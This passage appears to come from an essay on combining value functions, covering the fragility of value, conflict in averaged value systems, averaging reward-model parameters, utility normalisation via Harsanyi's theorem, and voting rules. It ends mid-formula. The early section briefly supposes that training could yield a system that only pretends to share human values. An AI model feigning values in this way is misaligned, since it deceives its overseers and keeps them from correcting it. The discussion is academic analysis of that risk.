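In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that these examples remove a whole component of value, so they tell us little about small errors. We could equally call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, but a system that learns from many examples tends to make a different kind of mistake. Image generators in 2022, for instance, almost never produced faces without noses. Grace adds that she can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. It's hard to see why a machine would be catastrophic if it had a slightly different concept of justice,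 or cared a little too much about satisfaction relative to joy.

Yudkowsky's examples are large errors in one dimension, and Grace's are small errors in many. If the standard is a narrow peak, an error of four widths in one dimension leaves 0.03 per cent of the value. Errors of a tenth of the width in each of forty dimensions leave 82 per cent, but errors of half the width in each leave only 0.7 per cent. Grace could therefore be right about each small error and still be wrong about their combined effect. She regards the question as quantitative and says nobody knows how close to human values is close enough. She also allows for a much worse failure, in which training produces a system that only pretends to share our values and could have almost any others.

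The analogy with faces is also weak because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser looks for the outcome with the highest score. As one participant in an earlier discussion of Grace's view pointed out, when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noisy patterns that don't look like anything. A function can be accurate about every ordinary face and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face.

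A slightly wrong value function may agree well with the right one across familiar outcomes, but a powerful maximiser searches a much larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, an outcome's top score on the wrong function gives us no information about its true value, and we should expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks this is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility, but he doesn't think it proves the claim, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

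Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences inside a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's standards such a future has lost nearly everything. Classical utilitarians have a great deal in common with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people can't trust anyone but themselves with the future, or even themselves after they have read another book. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks many people would do far better than a machine with alien goals.

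This is a problem for anyone whose reason for averaging people's value functions is that value is fragile. If people's considered values are so different that each person's ideal future is worthless to the others, the average is a set of narrow peaks, and maximising it satisfies hardly anyone. If people's ideals are acceptable to one another, their peaks must be fairly wide compared with the distances between them. Averaging is then more likely to work, but so is using one decent person's values. Grace similarly argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, and that a machine whose values fell inside it would be no worse in expectation than other people being in charge. Even one person might end up at different places in that region, depending on how their reflection happened to go.

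Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) study fragility in *No Easy Eutopia* by asking how many of the futures we might plausibly get are at least half as good as the best achievable one. They call a moral view "easygoing" if many futures meet that standard under it and "fussy" if very few do. In one of their models, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each of which varies randomly between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, but one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. A narrow peak is also a product, with one factor for each dimension, so moderate errors in many dimensions destroy much of the value.

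They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. For example, if value increases in proportion to resources and the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, a future is good only if it devotes most of its resources to almost exactly the right thing. Views that put an upper limit on value can be less fussy, but many still are. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may be vast, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the function is almost a straight line.

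Straight-line functions also change which split of the money scores highest on average. In the earlier example of clinics and parks, each extra unit of money did less good than the one before, and the best split gave parks 15.5 of the 100 units even though seven in ten functions counted only clinics. If every unit did the same amount of good, the best split would give clinics everything, even if just 51 per cent of the functions favoured them. Averaging value functions therefore leads to a mixture of the things they value only when returns diminish.

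Good futures could still be likely even if value functions have narrow peaks. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Similarly, the threshold for averaging depends on σ/*w*, not on *w* alone, so a narrow peak does little harm if everyone's ideal is close to the centre.

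The threshold can also be much lower if people make large errors in only a few dimensions. When the errors and widths differ between dimensions, the threshold is the product of √(1 + σ²/*w*²) over all the dimensions. Suppose that errors equal the width in five of forty dimensions and are a tenth of the width in the other thirty-five. Ten functions are enough for the centre to outscore a typical ideal, compared with about a million if errors equal the width in all forty. So the case for averaging depends more on how many parts of human values people get badly wrong than on how complicated those values are.

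We also have to decide how to measure the size of an error. Another participant in the same discussion objected that two value functions can seem close in human terms but be far apart in a machine's terms, and that nobody knows which measure of distance is relevant. The choice of measure affects both σ and *w*. The amount of value lost also depends on how hard a system maximises the function and whether people can correct it.

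### Conflict inside an averaged value system

Goetz's 2010 argument against averaging starts from a different idea of shape, the way a person's values fit together. He describes a value system as a network. Each node is a value, such as honesty or loyalty, and has a strength *v* between 0 and 1. Each link is a number *c* between −1 and 1, which measures how far two values recommend the same behaviour. The environment determines the links, so people differ only in the strengths. A system's internal conflict is

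conflict = −Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ

where the sum covers every pair of values. Strong values that recommend the same behaviour lower the conflict, and strong values that recommend opposite behaviour raise it. Goetz treats lower conflict as better.

To average several people's systems, he takes the mean strength of each value. Writing E for the mean over people, we get:

- mean conflict of the people's own systems = −Σ *c*ᵢⱼ E[*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ]
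- conflict of the averaged system = −Σ *c*ᵢⱼ E[*v*ᵢ] E[*v*ⱼ]
- extra conflict in the averaged system = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ Cov(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

The last line is the second line minus the first. The covariance, Cov, is positive if people who hold one value strongly tend to hold the other strongly too. Averaging therefore adds conflict if people tend to combine values that agree and avoid combining values that clash.

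Goetz reaches the same result by imagining a system that takes the strength of each value from a randomly chosen person. Because the person is chosen independently for each value, the expected product of two strengths is E[*v*ᵢ] E[*v*ⱼ], so a random system has the same expected conflict as the averaged system. He thinks evolution and reflection have made real people's values more consistent than those of random systems. If so, the averaged system has more conflict than a typical person's.

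His example has three values, A, B and C. B agrees fully with both A and C (links of 1), but A and C are opposed (a link of −1).

| | A | B | C | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second person | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | ½ | 1 | ½ | −(½ + ½ − ¼) = −0.75 |

The covariances account for the whole difference. Only A and C vary, and their covariance is 0 − ½ × ½ = −¼. Multiplying it by their link of −1 gives an extra conflict of 0.25. Randomly combining the two people's strengths produces four equally likely systems, whose conflicts of 0, −1, −1 and −1 also average −0.75.

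Goetz adds that an averaged system is unstable. Raising A from ½ to 1 brings the conflict back to −1, so an agent with the averaged values would have a reason to change them, possibly into something nobody intended. He considers this instability worse than the conflict itself for a machine that is supposed to keep its values permanently.

The algebra is correct, but the formula doesn't measure conflict alone. If the first person held B and C at half strength, they would score −0.25, which counts as much worse than −1 even though the two values still agree completely. Someone who held all three values at full strength would score −(1 + 1 − 1) = −1, the same as the two original people, even though A and C directly oppose each other. Scores improve with the strength of the values as well as their consistency, and averaging tends to replace a few strong values with many moderate ones.

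Readers raised a more basic objection, that values can be consistent without being good. A machine that wants only paperclips has no internal conflict. One critic argued that a rational agent should want a value function that represents what it cares about, however hard that function is to satisfy. Conflict can also be an ordinary trade-off. A shopper who likes large loaves and low prices has two values that usually recommend different loaves, but this is no reason to give up either value. Goetz replied that he meant moral rules, which often don't allow for degrees, as when someone tries to be both a soldier and a Christian who turns the other cheek. He also conceded that his preference for low conflict needed more justification.

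Another reader used the example of abortion. One side may think that abortion is terrible for the fetus and that banning it is a small hardship for women, while the other side thinks the reverse. Each view is comfortable to hold because all its considerations support the same conclusion. On an average of the two, both abortion and banning it do serious harm. This view is more conflicted but may be more accurate, since people often reach comfortable views through bias, for example by letting their overall feeling about an issue affect how they judge every detail.

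In the example of the three councillors and their bequest, their favourite buildings scored 10, 9 and 9 on their own value functions, an average of 9.3, but the highest score on their averaged function was 8. In general, an averaged function's highest score can't exceed the average of its members' highest scores, so averaging does make a value system harder to satisfy. In this case, however, 8 was the clinic's true value, and the councillors had expected more because each had overrated a favourite.

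Some of the debate concerned local optima, systems that no small change would improve. Goetz argued that people's value systems are probably local optima, and that such systems should be better than average. A reader replied with the function cos(2.02π*x*) for *x* between −½ and ½. It has local maxima at −½, 0 and ½, with values of about −1, 1 and −1. Their mean value is −0.33, lower than the function's overall mean of −0.01. However, the average of the three positions is 0, where the function is highest. Goetz objected that the example depends on the edges of the range, and the reader then described a function without edges that has many small bumps where it is low and few where it is high. Goetz accepted that such functions exist but thought them unusual. He also noted correctly that his result about conflict doesn't require local optima to be better than average, only that real value systems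 have less conflict than random mixtures of them.

That assumption is plausible but hard to test. Goetz supports it by observing that people's values come in bundles, and that vegetarians, for instance, seldom oppose welfare. But a bundle counts in his formula only if its values favour the same behaviour. If vegetarians support welfare mostly because their friends do, the link between the two values may be close to zero, and breaking up the bundle would add almost no conflict.

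In machine learning, averaging a group of models usually gives better predictions than its typical member does. Goetz argues that this works because training rewards the models for the same answers, so they all have the same goal, and combining them is like polling many people who share one value system. Averaging value functions is different because it averages the goals themselves. This is a good reason not to treat a compromise between values as pooled evidence. But if the value functions are mistaken estimates of one standard, they share a goal as the models do, and his argument has much less force.

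### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Goetz averages the strengths of people's values, which are parameters of their value functions, rather than the scores those functions give to outcomes. Unless the functions are simple weighted sums, this choice can make a large difference, even when the functions agree about everything.

Suppose two value functions both penalise inequality between the north and south of a town. Each has two components. One measures how much richer the north is than the south, and the other how much richer the south is than the north. A component that comes out negative counts as zero, so the sum of the two is always the gap between north and south. The only difference between the functions is the order of their components:

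| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | north − south | south − north |
| Function 2 | south − north | north − south |
| Average of the parameters | 0 | 0 |

The two functions give every outcome the same score, so averaging their scores changes nothing, but averaging their parameters produces a function whose scores don't depend on inequality. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in neural networks, because each training run can arrange the same knowledge differently.

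Averaging parameters is safer when the parameters are close together and the scores change smoothly with them. The average of the scores then differs from the score at the average parameters by roughly half the curvature (how fast the slope of the score changes as the parameter changes) times the variance of the parameters. In the earlier example of *x* and *x* cubed, at *x* = 2, the parameter is the exponent. The curvature at an exponent of 2 is 1.92 and the variance of the exponents 1 and 3 is 1, so the predicted difference is 0.96. The actual difference is 5 − 4 = 1. Narrow peaks have very high curvature, which is why averaging thirty people's ideal points and averaging their scores gave such different results.

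In 2024, Ramé and co-authors trained several reward models from the same pre-trained language model, so that their parameters corresponded, and then averaged the parameters into a single reward model. Running this model takes less computation than running every model and averaging the scores. In a test on summarising text, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. When some of the training data was deliberately mislabelled, averaging the parameters also reproduced fewer of the mistakes than averaging the scores did.

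A simple case suggests that averaging reward models' parameters suppresses what only a few models have learned more than averaging their scores does. Suppose a model's score for some feature of an answer is the product of two parameters. One model has learned the feature and has both parameters at 1, while another has not and has both at 0. Averaging the models' scores gives the feature a weight of ½, while averaging their parameters gives ½ × ½, or ¼. If only one model in ten has learned the feature, the weights are a tenth and a hundredth.

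Averaging weakens the influence of anything only one model has learned. This helps if the model has learned a mislabelled example, but it hurts if only that model accounts for something important, such as the families a ring road would evict. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the models share. Ramé and co-authors noted that if every reward model scored summaries by their length, the averaged model would too.

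## Choosing a common scale and weights

We could average the three councillors' scores because all three used the same points. But many value functions have no common unit. If we infer a value function from a person's choices, we can learn that the person likes the clinic much more than the library, but we have to decide how many points "much more" is. That decision can determine which option has the highest average.

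### Why the unit is arbitrary

A utility function is a value function inferred from preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. Suppose Ann likes the clinic best and the stadium least, so we score them 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between getting the library for certain and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the clinic and a 60 per cent chance of the stadium, the library scores 0.4.

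*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains why this method works. If Ann's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, every outcome between her best and worst matches exactly one such probability, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected score. Roughly, the axioms require that she can compare any two lotteries, that she prefers A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C, that adding the same chance of a third lottery to two others doesn't reverse her preference between them, and that no outcome is infinitely better than another.

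Our choice of 0 and 1 for Ann's scale was arbitrary. We could have scored the stadium 20 and the clinic 70, which would put the library at 40. We can multiply all her scores by any positive number and add any constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the new scores will describe the same preferences, because the library's score will still be 40 per cent of the way from the stadium's to the clinic's.

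Now suppose Bob has the opposite favourite, and we want to average the two functions.

| | Clinic | Library | Stadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | **0.55** | 0.5 |
| Average with Ann's scores multiplied by 10 | **5** | 2.35 | 0.5 |
| Average with Bob's scores multiplied by 10 | 0.5 | 3.7 | **5** |

Each building wins once, even though Ann's and Bob's preferences never change. Only the choice of units affects the ranking here. Moving Bob's zero by adding 100 to all his scores would raise every building's average by 50 without changing the ranking. Multiplying his scores by 10 has the same effect on the ranking as giving him ten times the weight, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we fix the units.

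Moral theories raise the same problem. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, give the example of halving people's average well-being in order to quadruple the population. This is wrong under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, but required under total utilitarianism, because total well-being doubles. Someone unsure which theory is right would want to know which mistake would be worse, but neither theory provides a way to convert its units into the other's.

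### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities that doesn't depend on errors cancelling. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, of how good lotteries are all things considered, obeys them too.
- The unanimity condition holds for lotteries. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

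Harsanyi also assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. The unanimity condition is much harder to defend without this assumption. He proved from these assumptions that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that is easy to follow for two people. Put each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Write V(*a*, *s*) for the overall value of an outcome that gives Ann utility *a* and Bob utility *s*, with V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1. Then compare two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss:

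- heads gives (*a*, *s*) and tails gives (0, 0)
- heads gives (*a*, 0) and tails gives (0, *s*)

Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0 in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of *s* or 0. Since both people are indifferent, the lotteries are equally good overall. Their expected overall values must therefore be equal:

½V(*a*, *s*) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(*a*, 0) + ½V(0, *s*)

V(0, 0) is zero, so V(*a*, *s*) = V(*a*, 0) + V(0, *s*). By the definition of Ann's scale, utility *a* is as good for her as a chance *a* of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Bob is at 0 either way, so unanimity applies again, and V(*a*, 0) = *a* × V(1, 0). The same argument works for Bob. Calling V(1, 0) Ann's weight, *w*, and V(0, 1) Bob's weight, *v*, we get

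V(*a*, *s*) = *wa* + *vs*

Since V(1, 1) = 1, the weights sum to one, so this is an average in the sense used so far.

The theorem is powerful because none of its assumptions involves addition. Someone who rejects averaging has to reject one of them, and each has its critics. Some egalitarians, for instance, reject unanimity for lotteries because two lotteries, like the pair in the proof, can be equally good for each person even though only one is certain to leave somebody much worse off than somebody else.

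The proof doesn't determine *w* and *v*. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy every assumption, and so do weights of 0.99 and 0.01. To treat Ann and Bob equally, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. To apply it, we must already know when Ann and Bob are equally well off, and we can't learn that from their separate preferences.

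The theorem also applies to only one fixed set of utility functions, a "single profile" (d'Aspremont and Mongin 2008, *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). It guarantees that weights exist for Ann and Bob's current preferences, but the weights could change if Ann's preferences did. Mongin (1994) proved a version that covers many profiles at once and argued that it answers at least one of the main objections to Harsanyi.

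### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi saw his theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it merely represents the overall ranking as a sum of numbers, which need not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, so that they prefer 5 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. If Ann and Bob each have 5 units, their total utility is 4.47. If Ann has 10 and Bob has none, it is 3.16, although total well-being is still 10. Adding these utilities therefore gives priority to the worse off, which classical utilitarianism doesn't do. The economist John Weymark later formalized the objection.

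In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being had a definite scale before he supplied one. If one cubic box is "twice as big" as another, that could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She suspects that "twice as well off" was similarly indefinite until decision theory offered a precise meaning. On this view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable meaning for the phrase and then proved that overall good is a weighted sum of well-being in that sense. Greaves accepts that he did not establish that the weights are equal.

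Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take the opposite approach, starting with an independent utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and showing that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of the sum that ranking uses. Greaves objects that this assumes an independent measure of well-being, which she doubts exists. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that a reply to the objection by Broome and Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think the reply settles the matter.

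Greaves may be right that much of this dispute is about words, but it matters in practice when averaging value functions from different sources. If Ann's scores came from lotteries and Bob's from a direct question about how well off he would be, the two functions may differ in curvature as well as in unit. For example, taking square roots turns levels of 0, 5 and 10 into 0, 2.24 and 3.16. This moves the middle level from 50 to 71 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest, and choosing a new zero and unit cannot move it back.

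### Equal ranges and equal variances

If there is no outside standard for comparing units, we can set them using the functions themselves. Normalisation by range rescales each function so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every function. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this for moral theories and called it the principle of equity among moral theories. It is appealing as a rule of fairness because everybody's best option counts as much as everybody else's, so people can't gain influence by writing down bigger numbers.

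Variance normalisation instead gives every function's scores the same variance across the options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour it. The two methods can disagree even in an example with five options and two functions, *f* and *g*.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *g* | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with equal ranges | 1.0 | **1.1** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
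| Sum with equal variances | **2.55** | 2.30 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from B to A gains 9 points on *f* and loses 10 on *g*, so A wins whenever one of *f*'s points is worth more than 1.11 of *g*'s. Both functions have a range of 10, so dividing each by its range leaves their points worth the same, and B wins. Dividing each by its standard deviation, which is 3.92 for *f* and 4.90 for *g*, makes one of *f*'s points worth 1.25 of *g*'s, and A wins.

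Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for variance, both of which start from the idea that functions with equal weight should have equal influence. A function that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so we might measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest function of that kind. If *m* is the mean of its scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the ordinary straight-line distance is

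√[(*x*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *m*)²]

This is the standard deviation multiplied by √*n*. Since *n* is the same for every function, equal distances mean equal variances. But the result depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest gap on any one option instead, the same argument supports equalising the ranges. If we add up the absolute gaps, it supports equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

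Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't know how weight will be divided among the functions, and we add a tiny amount of weight to one of them. The chance that this reverses the choice between two options is proportional to the gap, *d*, between their scores on that function. If it does, the gain by that function's own scores is *d*. The expected gain is therefore proportional to *d*², and the average of *d*² over all pairs of options is twice the variance of the function's scores. Equal variances thus give every function the same expected benefit from a little extra weight. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, we should equalise the average of *d* instead.

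A function's range depends only on its highest and lowest scores, so functions with equal ranges can still have very unequal influence on the average. For example, one function might score half of a hundred options 0 and the other half 1, as could happen under a theory on which only rights violations matter. Another might score one option 0, one option 1 and the remaining ninety-eight 0.5. Their ranges are equal, but the first function's standard deviation is seven times as large, and the second would hardly affect most decisions.

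Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a woman, Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories are given the same range, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

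Equal variances have a different weakness, which is that listing an option twice can make it lose. If the list of five options includes A twice, perhaps because two contractors submitted the same design, the standard deviation of *f* rises to 4.61 and that of *g* falls to 4.71. One of *f*'s points is then worth only 1.02 of *g*'s, and B beats A, *f*'s first choice, by 2.34 to 2.17. With equal ranges, the duplicate changes nothing. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists indifference to such clones among the tests for a normalisation method.

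We can fix this by counting each copy as half an option, but then someone has to decide how much every option counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting each option by the probability the decision-maker would have given to facing it before learning anything about the world. This keeps the scale from shifting as they learn, but few people could state such probabilities, and two people might state different ones.

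There is also the question of whether to normalise afresh for each decision. Suppose three functions have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *S* | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *T* | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If we normalise over only the two options available, each function becomes a plain vote for one of them. B then beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, so the choices run in a circle. If we keep the scale in the table for every decision, A, B and C average 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so C beats B and B beats A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a scale fixed across all decisions because it avoids such circles and lets a decision matter more on one function than on another. For example, telling a small lie may be a minor matter for a utilitarian but a grave one for a follower of Kant. To use a fixed scale,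 however, we have to know roughly where today's options fall among all the options anyone might face.

None of these methods has every property we might want. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* says that any method that respects unanimity and lets no single function dictate the result can be swayed by irrelevant options and manipulated by people who lie about their values. It adds that, in a sense, the search for a clearly superior method failed.

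### Extreme and unbounded functions

Without normalisation, the function with the widest spread of scores may alone determine how the average ranks the options. Suppose a hundred functions have equal weights, and one spreads its scores a thousand times as widely as each of the others. It then has about ten times as much influence as the other ninety-nine combined, even if they all agree.

Very small weights don't prevent this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism, but gives the remaining 0.0001 per cent to a theory that forbids lying except to achieve something as good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a saved life has the same value on both theories, which seems a natural way to line them up, then a lie is in expectation about as bad as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person should never lie to save anyone.

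Which function is the extreme one can depend on how we match their scales. Suppose we scale average and total utilitarianism so that they agree about a world with one person. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's well-being by one point is then worth 1 on the average view and eight billion on the total view, so the total view almost always prevails. If we instead make the two theories agree about a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the same change for the eight billion is worth 10¹⁰⁰ on the average view and eight billion on the total view.

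It is even harder to limit the influence of an unbounded function. If *f* always lies between 0 and 1 and *g* has no upper limit, then however little weight we give *g*, some conceivable option scores highly enough on *g* to outweigh any score on *f*. We can't equalise their ranges, because the range of *g* is infinite, and we can equalise their variances only if extreme scores on *g* are rare enough for its variance to be finite.

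We could bound *g* before averaging, but this would change some of its rankings. Suppose *g* scores an outcome by the number of lives saved. If we cap the score at 1,000, saving a thousand people scores the same as saving a million. A smooth limit avoids this. For example, replacing a score of *x* with *x*/(*x* + 1,000) keeps every score below 1 and still ranks more lives above fewer. But, as Greaves points out in discussing Sen's objection, a nonlinear transformation of a utility function changes its ranking of lotteries. On the new scale, saving 1,000 people with certainty scores 0.5, while an even chance of saving 10,000 or none has an expected score of about 0.45. The original function scores the gamble much higher than the certain option, because the gamble saves 5,000 people on average.

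If every function in the pool counted lives and we applied this bound to all of them, the average would reject a gamble that every original function favours. This violates the unanimity condition that Harsanyi started from. The bound may still be worth having when an extreme score is more likely to be wrong than right, but it can also suppress an extreme score that is right. For example, a function that gives weight to farm animals may have a very wide range because there are billions of them. If animals do matter that much, shrinking the function to match the others underweights the most important consideration in the pool.

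Normalising can also let one mistake greatly reduce a function's influence. Suppose that, in the example of five options, *f* scores every option correctly except E, which it scores at −90 instead of 0. Its range rises from 10 to 100, so equalising ranges cuts its influence on the choice between A and B to a tenth. Equalising variances does almost the same, because *f*'s standard deviation rises from 3.9 to 37. Without normalisation, the error would have lowered only E's average score, and E would not have been chosen anyway.

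### Two grounds for giving a function weight

A weight can reflect how likely a function is to be correct, or the right of the person who holds it to be counted.

When we pool evidence, weights should depend on accuracy. If one of the functions is exactly right, as in the example of Alice's flights, each function's weight should be the probability that it is the right one, provided the units are comparable. A function we know to be mistaken has no chance of being exactly right, so it is better to treat it as a measurement and weight it by its reliability. Suppose two judges err independently and without bias, with error variances of 1 and 4. Equal weights give an expected squared error of 1.25, which is worse than the 1 we would get from the better judge alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce it to 0.8. We can estimate such weights if we know the right answers in some cases, as in the tests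 on mixtures of AI agents, but for moral questions we usually have to guess the weights.

In a compromise, people who reason badly still have a claim to be counted. Bob may be careless about how a stadium would affect traffic, but he has to live in the town as much as Ann does. So equal weights are the natural starting point, and for the same reason it makes sense to stop a person with extremely intense preferences from dominating everyone else.

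The two grounds give different answers when people copy each other. If ten residents took their opinion of the stadium from one newspaper article, they provide little more evidence than one resident would, but they still have ten claims.

They also bear on whether we should normalise at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory treats a decision as unimportant, we should represent it that way, and we don't wrong the theory when it loses. This seems right for pooling evidence whenever we have some way to compare the stakes. Equalising ranges or variances would then discard that comparison, so it is at best a fallback for when we have no comparison or fear that one fanatical theory will decide everything. In a compromise, equal influence is closer to our aim.

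Even people who should have equal influence overall shouldn't have equal influence on every decision. If a road would cost one family its home and save each commuter ten minutes, equalising ranges for that decision alone would let two commuters outweigh the family. If the equalised ranges instead covered everything that could happen to each party, losing a home might take up half the family's range and saving ten minutes a thousandth of a commuter's, so it would take 500 commuters to balance the loss.

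Many real cases need both kinds of weight, because people have different interests and are also mistaken about their own. It makes sense to first pool the evidence about what each person values, giving more weight to their more careful judgements, and then combine the results with equal weight for each person. If Ann fills in three questionnaires and Bob fills in one, averaging all four would give Ann three times as much influence as Bob, even though her extra answers only make the estimate of her own values more precise.

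## How the aggregation rule decides the compromise

Value functions on a common scale can still be combined in different ways. Suppose nine people share a plot of land and have scored four plans for it on such a scale. Four of them gave one set of scores, three gave another and two gave a third.

| | Group of four | Group of three | Group of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Plan B | 7 | 9 | 0 |
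| Plan C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan D | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Every plan wins under at least one well-known rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (number of first choices) | **4** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of scores | 42 | **55** | 36 | 49 |
| Median score | 1 | **7** | 4 | 6 |
| Borda count | 14 | **17** | 9 | 14 |
| Maximin (lowest score) | 0 | 0 | **4** | 2 |
| Nash product | 0 | 0 | 262,144 | **1,778,112** |

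Plurality favours the largest group that shares a first choice, and it needs no scores. It counts only first choices, so A wins even though five of the nine people score it 0 or 1. A group can also lose by splitting its votes between similar options. If two of the four people who favour A preferred a near-copy of it instead, A and the copy would get two votes each, and B would win with three.

Ranking plans by their sum gives the same order as ranking them by their average. Both put the plan with the most total points first, regardless of who gets the points, and under B the group of two gets none. The median, which is the fifth of the nine scores in order, limits the effect of extreme scores. B's median would still be 7 if one person had scored it at 9,000, but it would also be 7 if the group of two had scored it at −1,000.

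The Borda count (here 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place) favours plans that most people rank fairly high. It needs no common scale because it treats every step in a ranking as equal. For the group of four, B is worth 3 points less than A and D is worth 1 point less than B, but each gap counts as one Borda point.

Maximin protects whoever does worst. It chooses C, even though C has the lowest total, because the group of two gets 4 points each instead of 2. It would make the same choice if there were seven million other people instead of seven. A single mistake can also change the result, since D would win if one person wrongly scored C at 1.

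The Nash product multiplies together everyone's gains over a fallback, which is what they would get without an agreement and is zero for everybody here. Proportional changes therefore matter. Moving from C to D halves two people's scores but raises four people's by a half and three people's by three-quarters, so the product grows by a factor of 0.5² × 1.5⁴ × 1.75³, or about 6.8. The rule never selects an option that gives someone nothing if another option gives everyone something, and it doesn't need a common unit. If both scores in the group of two were multiplied by ten, every product would be a hundred times larger and D would still win, but the option with the highest sum would change from B to C.

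### If one plan is truly best

Now suppose the nine people are all estimating how good the plans are by one common standard. The table gives four possible standards and the regret of choosing each plan.

| True scores of A, B, C and D | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C | Regret of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 4, 6 (the four are right) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 0, 9, 4, 7 (the three are right) | 9 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
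| 1, 0, 4, 2 (the two are right) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, 6, 4, 7 (nobody is right) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The nine people's scores are the same in every row, so no calculation from those scores can show which row is true. Plurality is the best rule in the first row, maximin in the third and the Nash product in the fourth.

We need to know something about the errors before we can prefer a rule. The sum makes good use of the scores if the errors are independent, unbiased and about equally large. The median is safer if a few people make enormous mistakes, and the Borda count is safer if people rank plans more reliably than they score them. If the group of two are the only ones who know that the plot floods, we should listen to them. It seems unlikely that four people would independently arrive at identical scores. If each group formed its opinion together, we might count each group once, which gives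 A 11, B 16, C 12 and D 15, so B still wins by one point.

If the nine people want different things, there is no true row to find, and the first three rows show how much each group gives up compared with its favourite plan. Plan B gives the groups 3, 0 and 4 fewer points per person than their favourites, and plan D gives them 4, 2 and 2 fewer. Choosing between B and D then depends on whether a larger total justifies giving two people nothing.

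### From the sum to the lowest score

Some of these rules belong to one family. If *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s score for a plan and the weights *w*ᵢ sum to one, the power mean of the scores is

(Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*)

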